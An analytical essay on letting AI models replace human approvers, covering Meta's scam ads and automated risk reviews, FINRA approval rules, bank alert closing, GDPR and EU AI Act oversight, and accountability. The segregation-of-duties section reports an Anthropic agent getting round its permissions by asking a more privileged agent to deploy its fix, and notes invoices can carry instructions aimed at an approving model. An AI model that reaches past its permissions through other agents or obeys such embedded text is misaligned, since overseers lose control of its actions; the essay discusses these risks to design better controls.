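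Jeff Horwitz, one of the two reporters, also tested the system by buying advertisements that promised a return of 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. They ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people, and Meta's software offered to improve the ads with AI. He had bought them through agencies with access to the protected accounts, so the test doesn't show how often Meta approves such offers from ordinary advertisers.

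The dispute has since moved to regulators and courts. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission accused Meta of failing to assess the severity of the problem of scam advertisements or to detect the fake accounts behind them (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026). It said the risk "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual assessments (Smalley, *European Commission*, 2026). If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its annual revenue, which would be more than $12 billion on 2025 figures. Meta rejected the finding and said it had removed 159 million advertisements in the past year.

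MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the Consumer Federation of America and Meta disagree over Section 230, a US law that protects websites from many claims over what other people post. Three users who say they lost money to fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes have also sued Meta, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). A company would have a much harder time using Section 230 to defend a false advertisement it published itself, because the words are its own.

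### Where the rules require a named approver

In the United States, a person must still approve many financial advertisements. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms, sets this requirement in *2210. Communications with the Public*. An "appropriately qualified registered principal", a supervisor registered with FINRA for that role, must approve a "retail communication" before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A retail communication is written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. The firm must keep a copy, the principal's name, the date of approval and the source of any statistics.

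The principal must also hold the right registration for the product. According to FINRA's guidance, the registration for approving material about mutual funds does not cover business development companies, a type of investment company with different rules. A model can read the draft first and suggest changes, but its approval doesn't replace the principal's. Some material doesn't need a principal's approval in advance, including posts in interactive online forums and material that neither makes a recommendation nor promotes the firm's products, but the firm must still supervise it.

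The content rules changed in October 2026. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, reports that the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a new exception to the ban on predicting investment performance. Firms will be able to show projected or targeted returns if they have policies to match the material to its audience, explain the assumptions and risks, and record where the figures came from. FINRA generally won't allow such projections in material for the general public. The sentence "We target a return of 7% a year" may therefore be acceptable in a document for experienced investors but forbidden in a social media post. A checking model needs the distribution list and the current rule as well as the text.

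In July 2026, FINRA proposed a larger change. *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) would replace the universal requirement with procedures each firm sets for deciding which kinds of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The firm would consider the complexity of the product, the experience of the person who prepared the material, how it will be distributed and any past problems. For communications that don't need prior approval, the firm would have to train staff, monitor what they publish and keep evidence of both. FINRA gave the speed and volume of AI-generated material as one reason for the change. The comment period closed on 11 September, and firms must follow the existing rule unless the SEC approves a change.

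The proposal also contains unusually good data on human sign-off. Firms must file certain communications with FINRA. A principal has to approve each one before filing, and FINRA's staff then check it again. FINRA's figures for 2023 to 2025 show how many approved items failed that second check. The middle row of the table was calculated by subtraction.

| Communications filed | Number | Noncompliant |
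|---|---|---|
| Before first use, by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
| Before first use, all others | 3,206 | about 6% |
| After first use | 172,898 | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is about 17,000 communications that a qualified, named person had approved and the firm had already used. Some had only technical faults, since FINRA counts any item that doesn't fully comply. The very high rate for new firms suggests that experience with the rules matters a lot, although new firms also have to file a wider range of material.

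These rates don't measure the share of errors the principals caught. Suppose a principal receives 1,000 drafts, 300 of them faulty, and corrects 200. Then 10% of the approved items are faulty, and the principal has caught 67% of the faulty drafts. If only 110 drafts were faulty and the principal corrected 10, the rate would still be 10%, but the principal would have caught only 9%. A large firm could learn more by giving a checking model its old filings without FINRA's review letters, then comparing the model's findings with those letters. Like Anthropic's estimate from past incidents, this would not show how often the model would miss errors that the principals caught.

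FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection from the proposal, because firms would remain responsible for their communications and could concentrate on the riskiest ones. It offers no trial to support this. In 2025 its staff took an average of 15 business days to review material filed after first use, so an advertisement that a firm wrongly approved could mislead investors for three weeks before the firm received a letter.

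*Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* goes further than FINRA, arguing that when a model drafts ten thousand communications, reviewing any one of them is "theater". It also argues that a firm should have to demonstrate control over the system that produces them. This is a persuasive objection to approving items one at a time, but reading a random sample is still useful. If a careful reviewer finds no faults in 300 randomly chosen items, the firm can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the ten thousand are faulty. That could still leave nearly 100 bad advertisements, which may be acceptable for minor wording errors but not for false promises about returns.

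Other commenters support the risk-based approach but want more detail. Collins asks how firms should document reviews done after publication. The International Council for Derivative Trading wants FINRA to confirm that only the qualifications of the reviewer on record count for AI-generated material. Otherwise a firm would have to assess the qualifications of a writing model, or of an employee who typed a one-line request. In response to an earlier FINRA notice, NASAA (2025), the association of state and provincial securities regulators, had warned that firms could cause harm by using technologies they had not fully understood, vetted and tested.

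## Compliance: risk reviews, alerts and legal duties

FINRA's rule specifies which role must approve a brokerage firm's advertisement. Many other compliance decisions have no such rule, so companies decide who checks whether a new feature is safe to launch, and banks decide who reads the warnings from their monitoring software. Some companies and banks now use AI models for this work. An error in a risk review or a wrongly closed alert can stay hidden for years, whereas a customer will usually notice a wrong price.

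### Meta's product risk reviews

Reviewers at Meta used to assess whether a change to Instagram, Facebook or WhatsApp could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false or violent content. Product teams couldn't release an update until the reviewers approved it. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. They drew on internal documents and interviews with current and former employees.

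Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision identifies areas of risk and lists requirements for addressing them. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met those requirements. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team wants more feedback, but the team now decides whether to ask for that review.

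A former Meta executive told NPR anonymously that the process would create higher risks if it meant "more stuff launching faster, with less rigorous scrutiny and opposition". Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more sympathetic. She said a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, because people can only do so much in the time available, but that people must also check the AI.

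Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited automated decisions on projects no person had assessed. The internal documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts could be true, since a new button colour on a teenager's settings page is a low-risk change in a sensitive area. But the safeguard depends on how reliably Meta identifies low-risk changes. The documents also suggested that the change would affect European users less, because Meta's headquarters in Ireland would still make decisions about products and data in the EU.

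The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objects to the whole idea. Writing for EPIC in *Does Meta Care About User Safety*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that a model reproduces patterns from its training and so can't identify a new kind of risk. They add that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve similar products. They also argue that a reviewer has to understand who will use a feature and in what social setting, which a technical description leaves out.

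The claim that models can't identify new risks is too strong. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed, although a bug is easier to define than a social harm. The argument about past approvals depends on how Meta built its system. Meta's public description mentions a library of policies and regulations but not past approvals. However, a library of lax policies would produce much the same result.

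One of EPIC's own examples shows that human review can fail in the same way. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved an internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. A model that applied this policy faithfully would have approved a chatbot that followed it, because the mistake was in the policy itself.

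### What Meta has reported since

In June 2025 a Meta spokesperson said, "We are not using AI to make decisions about risk" (The Guardian, *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI*, 2025). The statement went on to describe a tool that helps teams identify which legal and policy requirements apply to a product. The difference between this and an instant decision may be mostly one of wording. If the tool finds that no requirement applies and the team launches the feature without anyone else reviewing it, the tool has in effect approved it.

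Four months later, Meta cut jobs in the organisation that did the reviews. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes a memo from Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, about moving "from bespoke, manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process". Meta declined to say how many people it had laid off or how many still worked on privacy compliance, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025).

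*How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, March 2026) is the fullest public account of the company's AI review system. Protti writes that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and that its stated goal is for manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". The AI system fills in much of the paperwork, tells teams which requirements apply, and scans proposals and code for problems during development. In most cases it does "a first pass", while experts check its accuracy, oversee it and concentrate on new and high-impact cases.

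This leaves open how many launches a person approves. "Double checking for accuracy" could mean that an expert reads every result or that somebody reads a few each month. Suppose Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year and experts read 10% of them in full. The other 27,000 would go ahead on the model's decision, and if 1% of those decisions were wrong, 270 products or features would launch with a risk that a good reviewer would have caught. Protti writes that "the results are clear" but gives no error rate, audit results or count of problems found after launch.

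Some of this evidence may exist but not be public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, binds Meta until 2040 through its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). The order requires a privacy review before Meta introduces any new or modified product that collects, uses or shares users' information. Meta must document the decision, and must write a longer report if the product presents a material risk, for example because it is meant for children or uses health data. The order's section on the privacy programme doesn't require a person to conduct the review, but it does require an independent assessor to test the programme every two years and report to the FTC. If the two-year periods have run consecutively since the first assessment, the period that covers most of the automated process will end in 2027.

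Meta's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) describes the first of these assessments. Among other improvements, the assessor called for a stronger oversight role for the privacy organisation, to make it a more effective independent compliance function. Giving product teams more say over their own risks appears to do the opposite, although a central team that writes and tests the rules could still be independent of the people who follow them.

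Meta's settlement with American states in August 2026 also requires outside audits, and the auditor must publish summaries. Protiviti's *Beyond Meta* (2026) explains that these audits cover the company's promises on teenage safety, so they won't measure how well the AI risk review works. Meta's age checks do have a measurable standard. They may wrongly classify as adults no more than 10% of users aged 16 and 17, and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15. Independent testers must verify these error rates. Meta has published no equivalent figure for its risk reviews.

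Britain's regulator, Ofcom, has focused on who is accountable. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to make "suitable and sufficient" assessments of the risk of illegal content and of harm to children. After the NPR report, a group of charities and experts asked Ofcom to declare that it would not normally accept assessments produced wholly or mostly by automation. In their letter, published as the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), they also argued that a change this large to Meta's process might itself require a new risk assessment. Ofcom did not go that far. Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge* that Ofcom officials said platforms could use AI as long as people remained accountable. Ofcom also expects each platform to state who completed, reviewed and approved its assessment.

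### When the team seeking approval describes the product

Suppose a social network wants to suggest new friends to people who often visit the same places. On the questionnaire, the team truthfully answers that the feature collects no new location data, because the app already has the data, and that it isn't meant for children. The model rates the project low-risk and approves it. After launch, the app begins to suggest patients at an addiction clinic to one another by name.

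Every answer on the form was correct, and the model may have judged it perfectly, but the team didn't mention clinics because nobody on it had thought of them. A reviewer in a meeting might have asked which places the team had in mind, or what would happen if one of the two people was hiding from the other.

The form also determines the risk tier, so an omission that hides a danger from the model also keeps the project from reaching the people who might have noticed it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects carry a serious risk, and the teams' answers reveal it in 80 of them. A model that reads the forms without error sends those 80 to a person and approves the other 920, including 20 risky ones. Its recall is 100% measured against the forms but 80% measured against the products. Meta's auditors would agree with all 920 approvals if they reread only the forms, but if they examined 100 of those products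 directly, they would expect to find about two risky ones.

Teams also have a reason to describe their products favourably. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company doesn't primarily evaluate them on privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". An instant decision could make this worse, because a team that gets an unwelcome result can reword an answer and try again, whereas a human reviewer would probably remember the first version.

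Ofcom's review of platforms' risk assessments offers some evidence on how services describe their own risks. In 2025 it collected 104 records of these assessments, and its *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) found "notable issues" with their evidence, analysis of product features and governance. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) reports that one major platform rated itself low-risk for every harm it considered. At an event described in Resolver's *What Ofcom's Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, an Ofcom official said that in several cases a service that had detected no harm took this as evidence that the risk was low. Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety* notes that 69 of the 104 records named nobody as responsible for the assessment.

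These records cover whole services rather than single features, and the problems don't depend on whether a person or a model wrote the text. But the records suggest that a checker shouldn't accept a low-risk rating just because the applicant reports no known problem. They also show that an outside reader can improve the result. After Ofcom told 11 platforms that it had serious concerns, all of them sent revised assessments or more information, according to its *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026). Snapchat's revised assessment of illegal content will oblige it to adopt a broad range of safety measures.

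A company can rely less on the form by checking the answers against records the team didn't write for the review. Software can list the data fields the new code reads and the ages of the users who will see the feature. The system should also keep every version of the answers, so an auditor can see which answers changed after a refusal. Meta's scans of proposals and code may do some of this already. A model could also help by filling in the form, because it may include facts the team would have left out. But if a similar model then judges the form, both models may make the same mistakes about the product.

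### Anthropic's security reviews

Anthropic also lets teams approve their own projects if Claude rates the launch low enough in risk. Clinton describes an application that reads a project's design document and compares it with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use. Claude identifies possible weaknesses and suggests fixes. The security team allowed self-approval once it was confident that Claude assessed risk accurately.

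The checker at Anthropic can search beyond the team's submission, in an internal index of company policies, past decisions and related systems. Clinton says this captures information missing from the submission. For example, a team might write that its new dashboard contains no customer data, without knowing that one of the tables it reads includes customers' email addresses. The index could reveal the mistake, but not a decision that people made in conversation and never wrote down, or a danger that the company has not met before.

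Clinton reports that the system saved the security team most of its time, but doesn't say how the team tested Claude's accuracy, what share of projects are now self-approved or how many of those turned out to be risky. The design is better than a questionnaire alone, but there is no published evidence that it catches more risks.

A mistake at this stage is also less serious at Anthropic than at many companies, because the code still goes through several automated reviews and outside specialists try to break into major products before launch. Clinton considers detailed design review less critical than it used to be, because a team can now build several prototypes in hours. That reasoning works for security flaws, which later tests can detect, but less well for the friend suggestions. That code would do exactly what the team intended, so a code review or an attempted break-in would find nothing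 wrong with it.

### Alerts at banks

A bank's monitoring software raises an alert when transactions match a pattern associated with money laundering, such as repeated cash deposits just under $10,000. American banks must report cash deposits above that amount. An analyst reads the customer's history and either closes the alert or passes it to an investigator, who decides whether the bank should file a suspicious activity report with the government.

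Most alerts don't lead to a suspicious activity report. The Bank Policy Institute, an American trade group, surveyed 19 banks and found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. This ratio is only a rough guide to precision, because several alerts can contribute to one report and some reports begin with an employee's suspicion. A report isn't proof of a crime, and at the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports.

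An analyst who closes 24 of every 25 alerts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. In Anthropic's test with permission prompts, people who had seen many prompts caught fewer of the dangerous ones. A model doesn't get bored, and it can read five years of transactions for every alert. It could plausibly do better than a hurried analyst, but a bank needs the right figures to find out.

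Suppose 10,000 alerts include 400 that deserve a report. A model closes 9,000 alerts, 60 of them wrongly, and sends the rest to investigators. The bank can truthfully say that it cut manual work by 90% and that 99.3% of the closures were correct. But the model missed 15% of the alerts that deserved a report. If the bank rereads a random 1% of the closed alerts, the sample has about a 55% chance of containing none of the 60 mistakes.

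Nobody outside the bank is likely to point out those mistakes. A customer who is laundering money won't complain that the bank closed an alert. Honest customers know little about the process either, because American banks are not allowed to tell a customer that they have filed a report. Investigators seldom tell banks what became of a report. The bank may learn of its mistake only if a later transaction raises another alert or the police ask for the account records years afterwards. By then, it may have little record of why it closed the alert. American regulators stated in October 2025 that banks don't have to document a decision not to file a report. A bank that lets a model close alerts should document those decisions anyway, because otherwise it can't reconstruct what information the model had.

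Suspicious activity can also escape without raising an alert. In 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Metro Bank £16.7 million over a fault in the way data reached its monitoring system. Between 2016 and 2020 the bank failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions, worth over £51 billion. Junior staff raised concerns in 2017 and 2018, but the bank did not fix the problem then. A model that only reads alerts could not have detected the fault, because the missing transactions never reached the queue. Measures of how well a bank closes alerts do not include the work those staff did in noticing the problem.

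Published results on AI in this field cover several tasks. HSBC and Google Cloud reported in 2023 that a Google model identified two to four times as much suspicious activity as the bank's previous system, with over 60% fewer alerts. The model flags customers, and people still investigated the alerts. The figures come from the seller and its customer, and they can't include activity that neither system detected. They are encouraging evidence for using AI to raise alerts, but they provide little evidence on whether a language model can safely close them.

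Vendors now offer models that gather the evidence, draft an explanation and recommend a decision. They tend to advertise hours saved or the share of alerts handled, neither of which measures recall. Having a model draft the explanation may also weaken the human check more than is apparent. Suppose a model writes that a customer's cash deposits "are consistent with a restaurant business" and leaves out that the restaurant closed in March. The analyst who approves the note sees a plausible explanation and has no reason to look further. A second model that checks the draft may not catch the omission either, since models often miss what has been left out.

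A bank can test this by giving the model old alerts that led to reports, with the outcome hidden, and counting how many it would close. This shows which cases the analysts caught that the model would miss. It can't show how the model handles cases that the analysts closed by mistake, so the bank also needs experienced investigators to reopen a random sample of the alerts closed by the analysts and by the model. Some banks may hesitate to look for old mistakes that a regulator could punish, but American regulators said in a 2018 joint statement that gaps exposed by a pilot programme would not necessarily lead to action against the bank.

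American rules require a bank to have a designated compliance officer, written procedures and independent testing, but they don't specify that a person must read each alert. A model may therefore close alerts if the bank can show that its programme works, and the bank remains liable if it doesn't. A new EU regulation on money laundering, which applies from July 2027, allows automated decisions. It requires "meaningful human intervention" before a bank refuses or ends a customer relationship or changes how closely it checks a customer, but doesn't list closing an alert among those decisions.

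### Decisions about individuals under GDPR Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This would normally cover refusing a loan or rejecting a job application, but it would not cover approving a code change or the $32 price, because neither of those is a decision about a particular person.

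The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, give their view and contest the result. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health records.

Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply to a decision that a person signs. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal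 almost every time.

This matters for any company where a model recommends and a person approves. If the person nearly always follows the recommendation, a court could decide that the model's output was the real decision. European data protection authorities have also advised that human review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. Reviewers may rarely disagree with the model because it is usually right, so records of what they read and how long they took are better evidence of genuine review than how often they disagree.

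A model may be the only checker if the decision doesn't significantly affect an individual or if one of the exceptions applies. Otherwise a person has to consider the case properly. Adding a second model doesn't meet this requirement, because a decision by two models is still solely automated. The UK relaxed its own version of this rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits more automated decisions but keeps the right to human intervention.

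Article 22 could apply when a bank freezes a customer's account on a model's decision, which protects customers who are wrongly flagged. Closing an alert leaves the customer no worse off, and the law gives nobody a similar right to object when a model closes one by mistake.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the act classifies as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants or assess whether people can afford credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. A separate article requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

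These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The oversight has to suit the risk, so for some systems a trained employee who monitors the results and can intervene may be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in some uses by police and border authorities. Under the Act, a model may therefore do the checking for most high-risk decisions, provided people can effectively oversee it. But a hiring or credit decision must also satisfy GDPR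 Article 22, which may require more.

Most of the approvals discussed so far fall outside Article 14, because code review, advertising copy and product launches aren't on the high-risk list. A bank's model for closing alerts is probably outside it too, since the list doesn't mention money-laundering checks and makes an exception for detecting financial fraud.

The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. But Green found that even training doesn't eliminate the bias, so a company that relies on trained overseers should still test whether they catch planted errors.

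### Segregation of duties

Financial controls divide a transaction among several people so that nobody can both commit a fraud and hide it. One employee adds a supplier, another approves the invoice, a third sends the payment and a fourth reconciles the bank statement. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and the framework most of them use includes segregation of duties.

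Companies have long let software do part of the checking. A program might release a payment only if the invoice matches both the purchase order and the record of delivery. The law doesn't reserve that step for people, so a model may check individual transactions. But the company's chief executive and chief financial officer must still personally certify its financial reports.

Using separate models to enter and approve transactions doesn't by itself segregate duties. Suppose one model enters invoices and another approves them, and the same employee can edit the instructions of both. He tells the first to add a supplier he owns and the second to treat its invoices as pre-approved. The log shows two independent checks, but one person controlled the whole transaction. The company therefore has to ensure that nobody can change the instructions, data or permissions of both models. It should also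 keep supplier-written text away from the approving model as far as possible, because an invoice can contain instructions aimed at the model.

Agents can also undo the separation themselves. Clinton explains that the Anthropic incident agent that asked another agent to deploy its fix could only write documents, post in company channels and read production logs. Posting in a channel was enough to reach an agent with more permissions. Clinton concludes that a company has to count access to other agents as part of an agent's permissions. In the invoice example, an agent that can't approve payments could get around the control by messaging one that can.

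An auditor will also want evidence that the control worked all year. A fixed rule treats identical invoices identically, so an auditor can often test it with a few examples and confirm that nobody changed it. A language model may give a different answer to the same question on another day, or after an update that the company didn't notice. The auditor therefore has to test a sample of decisions from across the year, more as they would for an employee, and the company has to keep the model version, instructions and documents used for each decision.

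## Losses other than missed errors

An auditor can review a model's decisions in a log, but the log doesn't replace everything a human approver does. Suppose a checking model caught every error in the $32 price change that the product manager would have caught, including the missing footnote for German customers. Nobody would have agreed to answer for the page, one fewer person would know about the new price, and nobody would have had the chance to object to the increase. Researchers have measured some of the loss of knowledge and skill. The case that companies also lose responsibility and the chance for someone to refuse rests on court decisions, past accidents and argument.

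### Answering questions and facing consequences

When AI approval replaces human sign-off, a company can lose a reliable account of why a decision was approved. Suppose a German customer complains to a regulator six months after a price change. A product manager who signed off on the change can explain what the sales team told her, which risks she considered and why she thought a footnote was enough, and the company can check her account against her colleagues'. A model can also produce an explanation, but a new session has no memory of the decision. Unless the company kept the original record, the model has to infer the reasons from the pricing page, and it may give a good reason that played no part in the approval.

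The company can also warn the product manager or dismiss her, and in a licensed profession a regulator can bar her from the work. She knows this before she clicks "approve", so she has a reason to read the page carefully. A company can retrain or replace a model that makes mistakes, which may well prevent later mistakes, but the prospect of retraining or replacement doesn't make the model's check of the current page more careful. Nobody has measured how many errors the fear of consequences prevents.

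In *Releasing AI-generated software*, Seemann (2026) imagines a release process run entirely by models, with fewer defects than any human process. Some defects still reach customers. The company can put most of them right with a fix, an apology or a refund, but a few make people miss flights or lose their insurance. Seemann pictures a judge sentencing the person who signed off on the release, because an LLM can't be sent to prison.

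Seemann's real example is Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests, after which individual employees took the blame. It is a poor guide to what happens after an ordinary bug, because the cheating was deliberate. An American court sentenced James Liang, an engineer, to 40 months in prison in 2017, but he had helped develop the cheating software and knew what it was for. Someone who releases a faulty program in good faith is more likely to lose their job than to go to prison.

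### Authors who did not read the work

Under the Claude Code team's rule "You land it, you own it", the author of a change that no colleague has approved remains responsible for it after the merge. paddo adds that the team never counts an agent's approval as a person's, so its records at least don't suggest that a person reviewed a change when nobody did. Osmani (2026) similarly argues in *The Code Nobody Reads* that people can stop reading every line as long as a person owns the decision to ship each change.

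Suppose an engineer asks an agent to change how a shop calculates refunds. The agent writes 600 lines, a reviewing model approves them, and the engineer merges them without reading them. Customers who paid with two cards then get only half their money back.

The rule still works well for repairs. The shop knows whom to call, and the engineer can revert the change and make sure the customers get the rest of their money. It works less well for explanations. The engineer can ask a model what the code does, but there is no reason to find for accepting the risk to customers with two cards, because nobody considered it.

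Whether the rule makes authors more careful depends on how much time they have. According to Osmani, the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and nobody reads eight times as much code carefully. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading in 2024 would now need the whole working day. Osmani would let the owner decide how closely to read the code, based on how sensitive it is and how good the automated checks are. The owner then answers for a decision she did make, to let a refund change through unread.

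That is fair if she had time to read the change and the power to delay it, but much less fair if her manager counts her merges and would have asked why she spent the morning on one. According to Wang, the Claude Code team tracks human approvals per change, human comments, and how long a change waits for a person, with reverts and incidents as guardrail metrics. None of these would show that an owner didn't understand what she had merged.

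A change can also have an owner but no independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that in public projects, the developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. A company that reports "human-reviewed" changes should state whether it counts this developer as a reviewer.

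### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, reacted wrongly. "Pilot error" is an accurate description, but it omits the automation and training that had left the pilots so poorly prepared.

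A later case shows how hard it can be to divide the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety oversight. She was at fault, but Uber had given her a job with nothing to do for hours and then seconds to react.

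An approver who clears 60 AI-written changes a day is in a similar position. AI approval takes that person out of the crumple zone, which is an advantage, but the blame can move to the author, the engineer on call or whoever last edited the approval policy. Seemann expects people to accept this kind of responsibility and "play the odds", citing Denmark, where the traffic authority approved Tesla's supervised self-driving system in June 2026 on condition that the driver remains responsible. Many engineers will probably accept the same risk with code, because on most days nothing goes wrong.

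### Moffatt v. Air Canada and later cases

A company remains liable for what its software tells customers even when no employee has approved it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and asked for a refund of the difference, which Air Canada refused.

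In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

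The decision does not bind other courts, but the regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result two weeks later. A business information service had published a false notice that a company was about to be struck off for lack of assets, because its software had matched an official announcement to the wrong firm. The service argued that the process was fully automated, but the court held the service liable because it had chosen to run its business with that software.

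Companies have had more success when they warned people not to rely on the output. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked a radio host to embezzlement. The journalist who got the answer had seen warnings about errors and didn't believe the answer. A shop can hardly use that defence for its own price page, since it wants customers to believe the price.

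The vendor of an AI approver may share the liability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California in 2024 let a rejected job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software had screened applications, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The judge didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

These cases suggest that customers lose few legal rights when a model replaces an approver, but the company loses useful evidence. In a negligence case, it may have to show that it took reasonable care, and a human approver can testify about what she checked. Good test results for the model might serve instead, but not where a law requires a named human approver, as FINRA's rule does.

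### What reviewers learn

Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of code review at Microsoft is the usual evidence that review does more than find bugs. They interviewed 17 developers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and classified 570 review comments. Only 14% of the comments concerned defects. The largest group, at 29%, suggested improvements such as clearer names or simpler code. Osmani uses the 14% figure to argue that review was never mostly about bugs.

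The 14% is a share of comments and doesn't measure their value. One comment that prevents the loss of customer data may be worth more than 50 about names. The count also leaves out what reviewers learn from changes they read without commenting. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change and its context, so a good part of the work went into knowledge that reviewers kept afterwards.

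Rigby and Bird came closer to measuring that knowledge in *Convergent Contemporary Software Peer Review Practices* (2013). They compared the files each developer had changed with the files that developer had changed or reviewed. Review increased the number of files a developer knew about by 66% to 150%, depending on the project. A developer who had edited 40 files would know roughly 66 to 100 with review. If a model did all the reviewing, that developer would know only the 40 edited files, which is 40% to 60% fewer. This is an upper limit on the loss of knowledge, because a reviewer who only glanced at a file counts as knowing it.

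### Whether anyone needs a mental model of the code

The Claude Code team also names building shared understanding as one of the two jobs of code review. But according to InfoQ, the team claims that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase, meaning an understanding of how all the parts work together. InfoQ's headline attributes a stronger claim to Anthropic, that nobody *needs* one. Even before AI, probably nobody had a complete mental model of most large programs. It matters more whether each part still has somebody who understands it.

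Anthropic's two main substitutes are asking the model and writing things down. In its *Running an AI-native engineering org*, the old way to learn about a piece of code is to find the person who wrote it, and the new way is to "ask Claude first". Its *CLAUDE.md* describes a file of conventions, commands and common mistakes that the agent reads at the start of every session and the team updates whenever the agent gets something wrong. Anthropic presents this file as a place to keep knowledge that people used to carry in their heads.

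Both are useful, and a model that has just read the code may well describe it more accurately than an author who last saw it a year ago. But someone has to think of the question. The product manager learned about the $32 price because the pull request was sent to her for review, and she might never have asked a model whether any prices had changed. The file also leaves out most of what a colleague of five years knows, because Anthropic advises teams to cut it down to what a new colleague would need on the first day. The guide's requirements include "one engineer who knows the codebase well". If nobody reads the code for a few years, the company may no longer have such an engineer when the file needs correcting.

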